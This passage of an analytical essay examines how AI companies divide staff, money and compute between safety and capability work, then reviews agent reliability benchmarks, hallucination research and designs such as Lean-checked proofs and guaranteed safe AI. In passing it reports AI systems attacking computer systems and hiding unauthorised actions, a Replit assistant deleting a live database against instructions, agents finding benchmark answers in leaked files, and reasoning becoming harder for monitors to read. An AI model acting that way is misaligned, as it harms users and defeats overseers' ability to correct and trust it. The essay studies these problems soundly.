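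Published papers also don't capture everything that companies do. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps partly because the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. A company may also study its users without publishing much. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that measures how its Claude models affect the way people think, work and relate to one another. The same team uses the results to change the models' behaviour and write new tests, so its staff serve both agendas.

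Academics who want to study deployed AI are often short of data. The companies have complete records of what users ask and how the systems respond, while outsiders have only incidents reported in the press and a few collections of chats. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give verified academics limited samples of these records and give accredited auditors more. A sociologist studying persuasion and an engineer looking for false answers can use the same records, so the two agendas don't compete for data. Easier access would help both, though companies would need to put some staff time into protecting users' privacy.

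### People

The two agendas compete only for people who could work on either. These are mainly machine-learning researchers, who could also do capability research. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by company and university authors, but noted that academic experts constantly move to company laboratories and back. A company that hires a professor to work on its next product may therefore draw more expertise away from university reliability research than a local project on AI in schools does.

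Anthropic's interpretability team is the clearest recent example of specialists changing course. The team used to concentrate on a long-term project to break neural networks down into understandable parts and explain fully how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

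Lindsey gives several reasons, some of which come directly from deployment. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and interpretability researchers are among the few people who can help. The need for monitoring is also growing. Developers can often catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will have to look inside the models instead.

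Here, current systems do take effort from long-term research. A scientist who spends the autumn investigating an incident cannot spend it on a theory of how networks work. But the team has moved within the reliability-oriented agenda, from understanding neural networks in general to catching faults in the ones in use, whereas the diversion claim concerns researchers who leave that agenda to study classrooms or labour markets.

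How much Anthropic loses by moving away from its older project, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, depends on what that project would have achieved. Lindsey writes that such an account has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Tools of this kind already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, although the team does not think them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. If the complete account was decades away, the company has lost little and gained some useful tools, but if it was the only route to real assurance about very capable models, the loss could be large and would go unnoticed for years.

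A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made the same move as Anthropic's, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to directly solving problems that matter for AI going well. The team wanted to choose problems that suited its strengths and to measure progress by experiment. Because these are two of the leading teams in a small field, it is now more important that somebody else, perhaps in universities, continues the slower work. Malik's worry that researchers exploit what already works and neglect what might work better applies here, even though everyone involved is working on safety.

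### Money

Donors usually give money for particular purposes. A foundation that supports civil rights may pay for an audit of hiring software but have no interest in new architectures, so cancelling the audit would not lead it to fund architecture research. The two agendas compete more directly for funds with a broad purpose, such as a government programme for "trustworthy AI" that both sociologists and engineers can apply to.

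The sums also differ greatly in size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. The philanthropies' 2023 pledge, which was not for a single year, equaled about 5% of those training costs. If the donors had given all of it to reliability research instead, it would have helped university departments a great deal but barely changed the balance between safety and capability research across the industry.

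A company's directors decide how to divide its money, and the law gives them some freedom. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This allows them to spend money on safety that could have gone toward increasing profits. The duty to balance does not set a minimum share for safety, so outsiders have to look at how the company uses its resources, above all its chips, to see how the directors weigh these interests.

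### Computing power

Competition is easiest to see for chips. An AI company uses computing power, or "compute", to serve customers, develop more capable models and make those models safer (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). A chip can't answer a customer's question and train a model at the same time. Gan, an economist who models where extra compute for safety should come from, quotes Anthropic's filing, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", so managers can move it from one use to another. According to the filing, demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity. The filing also says that some of the infrastructure could prove poorly suited to the company's needs if those needs change, so the pool may be less flexible than the phrase suggests.

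The best-known attempt to reserve a share of computing power for safety failed. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team doing this work. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed, and that at OpenAI safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Fortune magazine then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

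Leike knew the team's situation first-hand, and the magazine's unnamed sources gave a similar account. Neither account shows how the company used the chips that the team didn't get. Leike blamed products in general, but training the next model may have taken more of those chips than running the last one for users.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the share of its compute set aside for safety would have shrunk, because the pledge covered only compute "secured to date". If a company sets aside 20 of its 100 units of compute for safety and its total then doubles every year, it has 400 units after two years, and the 20 units are only 5% of the total. A pledge of 20% of whatever compute the company has at the time would have grown to 80 units.

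In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee their AI agents. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety during one week. The estimate relies on labels that staff applied as best they could. These labels are a matter of judgement because work that makes a model follow instructions more dependably can count as either safety or capability research.

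According to Gan's reading of the company's accounts, paying customers took at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and users who do not pay. Combining these figures with the 6% gives a rough picture of early 2026. Out of every 100 units of compute, paying customers would get 27. If the other 73 all went to research, safety would get a little over 4 of them, though the true figure is probably lower because some of the 73 serve free users and internal needs. To double that estimated amount for safety, the company could take about a sixth of what it gives to paying customers or about 6% of everything else.

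Safety research at Anthropic competes with customers for chips, but it competes more with capability research. Gan infers from the filing that the company sells less computing power than its customers would buy so that it can keep more for research. If that is right, managers already value using a chip for research above the revenue it would bring in. They could slow capability research and give safety researchers more chips without turning away any more customers.

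The split of compute between research and customers varies between companies and can change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Gan cites suggest that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. The share of compute that Anthropic devoted to paying customers seems to have fallen over roughly the same period, or shortly after. How well a company sells its products does not by itself determine how much compute it has left for research.

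AI companies can also add compute over time. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it spent in the same quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute does not go to frontier AI, so leading AI companies can still buy chips that other firms would have used. A safety team that loses chips to a product launch this month may therefore have more than ever next year, if its share of the company's compute does not fall too far.

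Research on AI's social effects hardly competes for chips, because deploying AI uses a great deal of compute but studying the results uses hardly any. The hiring audit needed records of past decisions, and a classroom trial of an AI tutor needs pupils, teachers and tests. The tutor uses compute whenever a pupil asks it something, but far less than a company uses to train a model or serve millions of people. Some newer methods have a language model read large numbers of conversations, which takes more compute, though still little by the standards of a large AI company. Discouraging the study of deployed systems would therefore free almost no chips for safety research.

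### Does product revenue pay for safety research?

Companies that sell AI can answer that customers pay for the chips they use. A laboratory without products would have to depend on donations or patient investors, and it might be able to afford only a fraction of the safety research that a successful company can. On this view, using chips to serve customers now helps pay for several times as many chips for research later.

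Anthropic's finances give the argument some support. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, the company's 2025 revenue of about $4.5 billion covered less than half of its expenses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. By then, customers were paying for the company's research, including whatever it spent on safety. Even while a company is losing money, investors support it in large part because they expect it to sell products.

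But revenue pays for everything the company does, and most of its research compute goes to capability. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute, of which 6 go to safety. If its revenue lets it buy four times as much and it keeps the same proportions, safety researchers have 24 units instead of 6, and other researchers have 376 instead of 94. If a safety problem stays equally difficult, four times as much compute should help to solve it sooner. If the problem gets harder as models become more capable, the extra safety work may only keep up with the dangers that the extra capability work creates. Supporters and critics of the revenue argument can disagree about whether safety problems get harder in this way, even if they agree about the company's finances.

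Whether a company is short of money or chips also matters. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. A little more revenue this year would hardly change what such a company's safety researchers can do, but they could immediately use the chips that earn it. Revenue matters more over a longer period, because Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute and will need money to pay for it.

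Sutskever took the opposite approach after leaving OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company intended to avoid the distraction of product cycles. Investors gave it billions of dollars although it had no product to sell, so research on advanced AI can be funded without revenue. Few other researchers could raise that much on their reputation alone, and the investors presumably expect the company to sell something eventually.

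## How reliable have current AI systems become?

The case for shifting effort to new designs depends on the claim that developers cannot make current designs reliable enough by adapting them. In 2021 Marcus and Davis supported this claim with examples of models failing at simple things. Developers have since fixed the most clear-cut of those failures, and the most accurate agents in a recent study succeed at about 80% of their tasks. But the same agents can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, and their stated confidence is a poor indicator of which answers are wrong.

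### The failures of 2021

Marcus and Davis doubted that a foundation model could convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner. An assistant such as Siri does this by looking up the exchange rate in an online database and multiplying. They wrote that foundation models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to use a database.

Developers worked around both problems by giving models "tools". The developer lists the available actions, such as searching a database or running a short program, and the model writes a request in a set format. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before continuing. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, agents opened spreadsheets, ran code, searched the web and changed bookings in a simulated airline's database. AI systems can also write mathematical proofs that pass a computer check, which requires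 far more than multiplication.

An agent with access to a database can also damage it. In the airline tests, every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. In actual use, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. These systems can now do arithmetic and look up information in databases, but they sometimes make mistakes in both.

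The other three examples concerned negation, common sense and medical advice. BERT completed "A robin is a" with "bird", but gave the same answer after "A robin is not a". Given a story about someone who pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drinks it and dies. When a tester posing as a patient asked whether they should kill themselves, GPT-3 answered, "I think you should."

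Newer models have replaced BERT and GPT-3, but that does not settle how common these faults are now. A single exchange can show that a fault occurs, but not how often. A good answer to the same question today would also reveal little about the failure rate, since a model may handle one wording well and another badly. Suppose a chatbot gave lethal advice in one of every 10,000 conversations with people in crisis. A tester who tried 100 conversations would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a million such conversations would include about 100 with lethal advice. Showing that developers have overcome a fault like this requires a failure rate measured over many cases and wordings.

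### When 90% is not enough

The outcome-consistency score introduced earlier is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. If an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs on every task, it scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. At 50% it scores 0. At 10% it scores 0.64 again, because a user can plan around an agent that nearly always fails.

An agent that handles a request correctly 90% of the time is less dependable than it sounds. If eight customers make that request, the chance that all eight get the right result is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Developers often report pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For this agent and eight attempts, it is 99.999999%. That figure is useful to a programmer who can test eight versions of some code and keep the one that works, but not to a customer whose refund depends on a single attempt.

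Errors also build up within a long task. If a task takes twenty steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all twenty right in about 82% of attempts. At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%. To finish nine attempts in ten without an error, the agent would need about 99.5% per step.

These calculations assume that errors are independent and that any single error makes the task fail. A real agent may notice a mistake and correct it. If the agent that gets each step right 95% of the time corrected half of its errors, it would complete about 60% of its attempts instead of 36%. But an early mistake can also make later ones more likely.

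Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Two agents that each fail on 5% of tasks will both fail on only 0.25% if their failures are independent, but on 5% if they fail on the same tasks. A company that uses a second copy of a model to check the first may therefore gain very little.

AI systems need to be more reliable when no person checks their work. Coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review the code. In *New Paper*, a post about an early draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings would need accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They do not think that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

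### Twelve measures, fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over about 24 months up to May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The questions were chosen to be simple for people, who typically get more than 90% right. In τ-bench, the AI agent handles customer service for an imaginary airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up records, and issues refunds or changes bookings under the airline's rules. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

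Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with simulated breakdowns such as timeouts, and with harmless format changes, such as writing 2:00 PM instead of 14:00. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the records for broken rules.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public scoreboard, gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column below shows the scores of the most accurate agent, which succeeded at 80% of tasks.

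| Dimension | Measure | What it captures | Range over 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same success or failure on every run | 0.55–0.87 | 0.85 |
| | Choice of actions | Same mix of actions on every run | 0.77–0.90 | 0.79 |
| | Order of actions | Same sequence of actions on every run | 0.58–0.78 | 0.63 |
| | Resources | Similar cost and time on every run | 0.68–0.81 | 0.74 |
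| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools break down | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Wording | Accuracy kept when instructions change wording | 0.76–0.96 | 0.90 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between average confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 | 0.80 |
| | Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 | 0.54 |
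| | Brier score | Closeness of confidence to the result, task by task | 0.43–0.84 | 0.81 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 | 0.99 |
| | Harm | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 | 0.88 |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

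In an early draft, an error in the outcome-consistency formula gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs agreed. The range of 30% to 75% in that draft was therefore the share of tasks on which an agent got the same result in all five runs. The corrected scores are higher, and they slightly overstate the agents' consistency because five runs can agree by luck. An agent with a true 50% chance of success on every task would average about 0.2 over five runs, not 0.

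The researchers also discovered that agents could find some of the GAIA answers in a file in their working folder or on websites that host copies. They closed these loopholes before producing the final results.

### What improved and what did not

Agents cope well with broken tools. Most models retry after a timeout or find another way, and a renamed data field seldom confuses them, although the tests covered only some of the changes a deployed agent would meet. Rewording the instructions causes more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can start an agent on a different web search and each later step then builds on the mistake. The same misreading does limited damage on τ-bench because the agent has only a few valid actions to choose from.

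Rule-breaking has also declined. The least accurate agent broke a rule on a third of its tasks, while the most accurate did so on about 1%. Most of the remaining violations are of low or moderate severity, but a few expensive ones could still make an agent unsuitable for handling money unsupervised.

Progress on consistency has been much slower. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the cost of a task can vary widely between identical runs. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. An agent can also score high on consistency by failing regularly. The least accurate agent succeeds at only 17% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, well above three agents that succeed at about half.

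The results for predictability are mixed. Calibration has improved a great deal, so when a recent model's average confidence is 80%, its success rate is more likely than an older model's to be close to 80%. Discrimination has not improved as much. An agent's discrimination score is the chance that it was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A coin toss would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54. Its confidence levels could give a user a fair idea of how many of its answers are wrong, but almost no help in identifying which ones.

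Overall reliability has risen moderately on τ-bench but barely at all on GAIA, where Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 more accurate than the models they replaced but no more reliable. The structure of τ-bench's airline tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. The small number of tasks may also matter, since each of the 26 is worth nearly four percentage points of accuracy.

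Both benchmarks cover only a narrow part of what people use agents for, and the researchers tried only one way of connecting the models to tools on each benchmark. The tracker's newest models date from April and May 2026, so it does not cover later systems such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Do accuracy and reliability rise together?

If more accurate agents are also more reliable, capability research might make separate work on reliability unnecessary. The tracker's scores seem to support this at first. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would mean that they rise together perfectly.

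Most of that correlation comes from predictability, which has a correlation of about 0.93 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for consistency and only 0.31 for robustness. The link between accuracy and predictability is partly a result of how the Brier score is calculated. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reports complete certainty therefore gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Its score rises when it succeeds more often, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish successes from failures.

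The three most accurate agents score 0.80 or 0.81. Each would have scored 0.83 or 0.84 by always stating its own average success rate, whatever the task.

Rabanser and colleagues are right, then, that accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring reliability, but their description of the gains in overall reliability as "small" is debatable. Accuracy rises from 17% for the least accurate agent to 80% for the most accurate, while overall reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.85. Even the weak agents do well on robustness, though, which leaves the overall score little room to rise. Reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less when both are measured by their distance from a perfect score. The most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate one and is about half as unreliable.

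Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection in principle. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could rightly be certain of every answer. But developers keep writing harder benchmarks as their models improve, so perfect accuracy is a long way off.

### Why language models state falsehoods

Some unreliability comes from models answering when they don't know, which produces plausible falsehoods that researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, trace such answers to both stages of training.

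In pre-training, a model learns to imitate the statistics of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier job of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random falsehoods. A language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

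error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes something false, and the misclassification rate is how often it fails the test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures one way the model's probabilities can differ from the frequencies in the text, and pre-training pushes it towards zero. The factor of 2 appears because falsehoods make up only half of the test.

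A model can learn the patterns of spelling, so it seldom misclassifies a spelling or misspells a word. Birthdays have no such patterns, so if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can do no better than chance at recognising the right date, and its misclassification rate is close to 0.5. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies: the right date and "I don't know". If the replies in the training text are usually dates and rarely "I don't know", the formula gives an error rate of about 99%, less δ.

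For facts such as birthdays, a model's error rate after pre-training should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. Removing every error from the training text would not solve the problem, because some facts would still be missing from it.

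This result applies only to the model that comes out of pre-training. In post-training, developers could teach it to say "I don't know", and they have reduced hallucinations considerably. Kalai and colleagues think the rest persist because of how the field scores models. Nine of ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so on those a model that guesses will always do at least as well as one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower than o4-mini's.

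One proposal is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of reducing wrong answers in four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% of the questions to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Wrong answers also fell by about two thirds for GPT-5 and Grok 4, and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer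 judged on accuracy alone would reject the method. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question and told the models to guess if errors carried no penalty, the method improved every model's score.

The models were still badly overconfident. Without the check, and with a penalty of 3 points or more for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

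Variation between runs is a nuisance to customers, but the experiment also makes use of it. When a model gives two different answers to the same question, the disagreement is evidence that its answers are unreliable. This check takes extra computing and misses any error that the model makes both times.

### Can current designs avoid stating falsehoods?

Some researchers think that hallucination is unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee a minimum rate of hallucination, and that bad incentives raise the rate further. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. It concludes that if the proof is correct, the practical aim should be to manage and disclose errors rather than eliminate them.

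OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 work, replies that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which seems to include "I don't know". OpenAI accepts that no model will answer everything correctly, since some questions have no available answer. The two positions can both be right, because a model that cannot answer every question can still abstain when it is uncertain.

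Tests of existing models show much room for improvement. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on classifying microbes with invented names, with the option to reply "NA" for an unknown species. Individual models still classified between 0.5% and 92% of the invented species. GPT-5-nano did best, ahead of the larger GPT-5, so a model does not need to be very large to avoid this error. A model could also do well by replying "NA" too often, even for real species, which a test with invented names would not detect.

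In ordinary use, models still tend to sound sure when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". As a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, hedging scored 0.56, where chance is 0.5. When models attempted questions that left out necessary context, such as which person or place was meant, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption only 6% of the time.

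Web search reduces errors, but when a search finds nothing, scoring that gives credit only for answers still rewards guessing. A new architecture would not necessarily help either. The proof by Kalai and colleagues does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction, so it would also apply to another kind of network that learned to match the same text.

Other errors come from the model itself. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", partly because language models read text in chunks, not letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

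Kalai and colleagues also point out that a system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to any question they couldn't answer. Such a system would be little use as a general assistant, but it shows why critics want AI systems to include explicit stores of knowledge.

### What is left of the premise

The premise is false in its strong form. Developers have made current designs better at arithmetic, database look-up, calibration and following rules by changing the training and the software around the model. A language model that uses a database and a calculator is already closer to the combination of learning and explicit knowledge that Marcus and Davis wanted. They may have been right that a large network alone would not be enough, but systems built around one have done much of what they doubted was possible.

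The premise is still persuasive for work that nobody checks. Penalising wrong answers makes a model more likely to abstain, but it will abstain on the right questions only if it can identify which of its answers are doubtful. This ability, called discrimination, is where progress has been weakest. A hospital or a bank can use an agent that fails on 10% of cases if the agent flags most of those failures. If the agent cannot flag them, someone has to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of automation.

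Slow progress so far may also reflect developers' priorities. Rabanser and colleagues suspect developers have been training for calibration and safety but not yet for consistency or discrimination, though companies keep the details of training secret. They calculated from their early draft that agents would be perfectly reliable within three years if reliability kept rising at the same rate. They do not expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

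Developers could test the premise more fairly by training several generations of models specifically to behave consistently and recognise their own errors. If the scores on GAIA still hardly moved, the critics would have much better evidence than they had in 2021.

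## Could a different design give more trustworthy AI?

No rival design has yet produced a general assistant more dependable than the leading language models. The best results of 2026 come from pairing a language model with software that strictly checks its work. This makes even an unreliable model useful if someone can state exactly what counts as a correct answer. Two research programmes are more ambitious. Guaranteed safe AI would extend such checks to the physical world, and "Scientist AI" would estimate probabilities without pursuing any goals. Both have detailed plans but no working general system.

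### What Marcus and Davis asked for

In their 2021 critique, Marcus and Davis listed seven abilities they thought any general AI would need. Three concern the system's knowledge. It should keep a record of the current situation and its history, as a household robot must keep track of what is in the house. It should store general facts in a form it can reuse. For example, it should infer from "Most people in Warsaw speak Polish" that Lech from Warsaw probably speaks Polish, and that a visitor might want to learn a little. It also needs common sense, starting with a basic grasp of time, space, causality, physical objects and other minds.

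Three more abilities concern what the system does with its knowledge. It should not only recognise things but also work out how they relate, so that after watching someone mix two juices and drink them, it realises that the person is no longer thirsty. It should understand a whole from its parts, which linguists call compositionality, as people do when they hear of "the woman who went up a mountain and came down with a diamond" and can tell that she now has a diamond. And it should draw conclusions, for instance that a mixture of two harmless juices is unlikely to kill anyone. The remaining ability is to represent and reason about human values, so that a medical chatbot does not recommend suicide.

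This list names abilities without specifying a design, and a system could have all of them without being reliable. A robot with an excellent memory and flawless logic will still look in the wrong cupboard if its record of the kitchen is out of date. The list is more useful for diagnosing failures. If a model fails because it loses track of the situation, an explicit record of it should help, and engineers can test whether it does.

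### Joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning

Marcus and Davis wanted to combine machine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning, an approach researchers call neural-symbolic AI. The neural network turns messy input, such as photographs, speech and loosely worded sentences, into symbols. The symbolic part then applies written facts and rules to them.

Suppose an assistant reads "Lech moved here from Warsaw last year". The network converts the sentence into a record that Lech is from Warsaw. The symbolic part combines this with the stored fact about Warsaw and concludes that Lech probably speaks Polish. It always draws the same conclusion from the same record, and a person can read each step. If Lech is actually from Warsaw, Indiana, the conclusion is wrong, but an engineer can find and correct the faulty record more easily than a mistake spread over billions of weights.

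Some of AI's best-known successes combined methods in this way. In AlphaGo, neural networks suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, while a search program works through the consequences under the exact rules of Go. Marcus and Davis also cited Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with a mixture of specialised techniques, and the poker program Libratus. But each was built for one game. Go has a short, complete set of rules, whereas nobody has managed to write down the rules of everyday life with all their exceptions.

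A language model that queries a database is only a loose hybrid, because the model usually controls when to run a query and can misreport the results. In a stricter hybrid, the symbolic part determines the final output, and this has worked very well in mathematics.

### An unreliable prover and a strict checker

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces and straight edges in any number of dimensions. On a cube, you can get from any corner to any other by following at most three edges. A cube has n = 6 faces in d = 3 dimensions, so this equals n − d. In the early days of linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints, Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that needs slightly more. Mathematicians then asked whether the number of edges needed is always below some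 polynomial in n and d, such as n²d.

The mathematician Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried without success to prove or disprove the conjecture. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof, which describes polytopes whose longest routes grow faster than any polynomial.

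Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports believing the result without looking at the proof because it came with a certificate from Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone first writes the theorem in Lean, with exact definitions of terms such as "polytope" and "edge". The AI system then writes a proof in the same language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If a step fails, Lean rejects the proof and the AI system can try again.

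With a checker, repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a high one. Suppose that a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and Lean identifies any that are valid. Pass@k is therefore the right measure here, unlike in customer service. The model can be inconsistent and overconfident, because nobody relies on its assessment of its own proofs.

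Without Lean to check a proof, readers have to be more careful. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even with Lean, people must check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, if someone defined "edge" wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

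### Why most tasks are harder to check than proofs

The Hirsch result also shows that a formal statement can be correct and still hardly affect anyone who uses the software it concerns. The conjecture matters because the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, moves from corner to corner of a polytope. If some routes are extremely long, the method must sometimes be extremely slow. But Huiberts calls this picture of the method "a gross oversimplification". Real software slightly shifts the constraints as it runs, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that versions which do this are fast. Huiberts also passes on an AI system's reading of the disproof, according to which its smallest polytope has a number of dimensions written as 1 followed by ten quintillion zeros.

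In other work, a gap between the formal statement and the real aim can do harm. For example, if an AI system writes letters for patients leaving hospital, a program can check that every drug in the letter appears in the patient's record and that every dose is within the permitted range. It cannot check that the letter mentions what matters most, or that a frightened patient will understand it, because nobody has defined those things exactly. It also cannot check whether the record itself is right. A model that makes 500 attempts to satisfy the program will end up with a letter that passes, but not necessarily a good one. Training the model to pass could make its letters worse, because it would reward letters that pass even if they neglect everything the program doesn't check.

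Strict checking suits tasks where people can state the goal completely and where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Much of mathematics meets both conditions, as do some parts of programming and chip design. Advice, teaching and most office work meet them only partly.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending mathematical guarantees to systems that act in the world. The paper argued that testing alone is not enough. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also compared AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and failures fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

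They also considered a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help from a test driver. This is weak evidence that the car fails less than once per million miles, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing the distance without one. The test also stops representing real driving conditions if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

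A guaranteed safe system would have three components besides the AI itself:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It has to cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where possible, err on the side of caution. It must also allow for risks whose odds nobody knows.
- A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
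- A verifier supplies evidence that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The best evidence is a proof that covers every possible input. An upper limit on the probability of a violation is weaker but may be easier to get.

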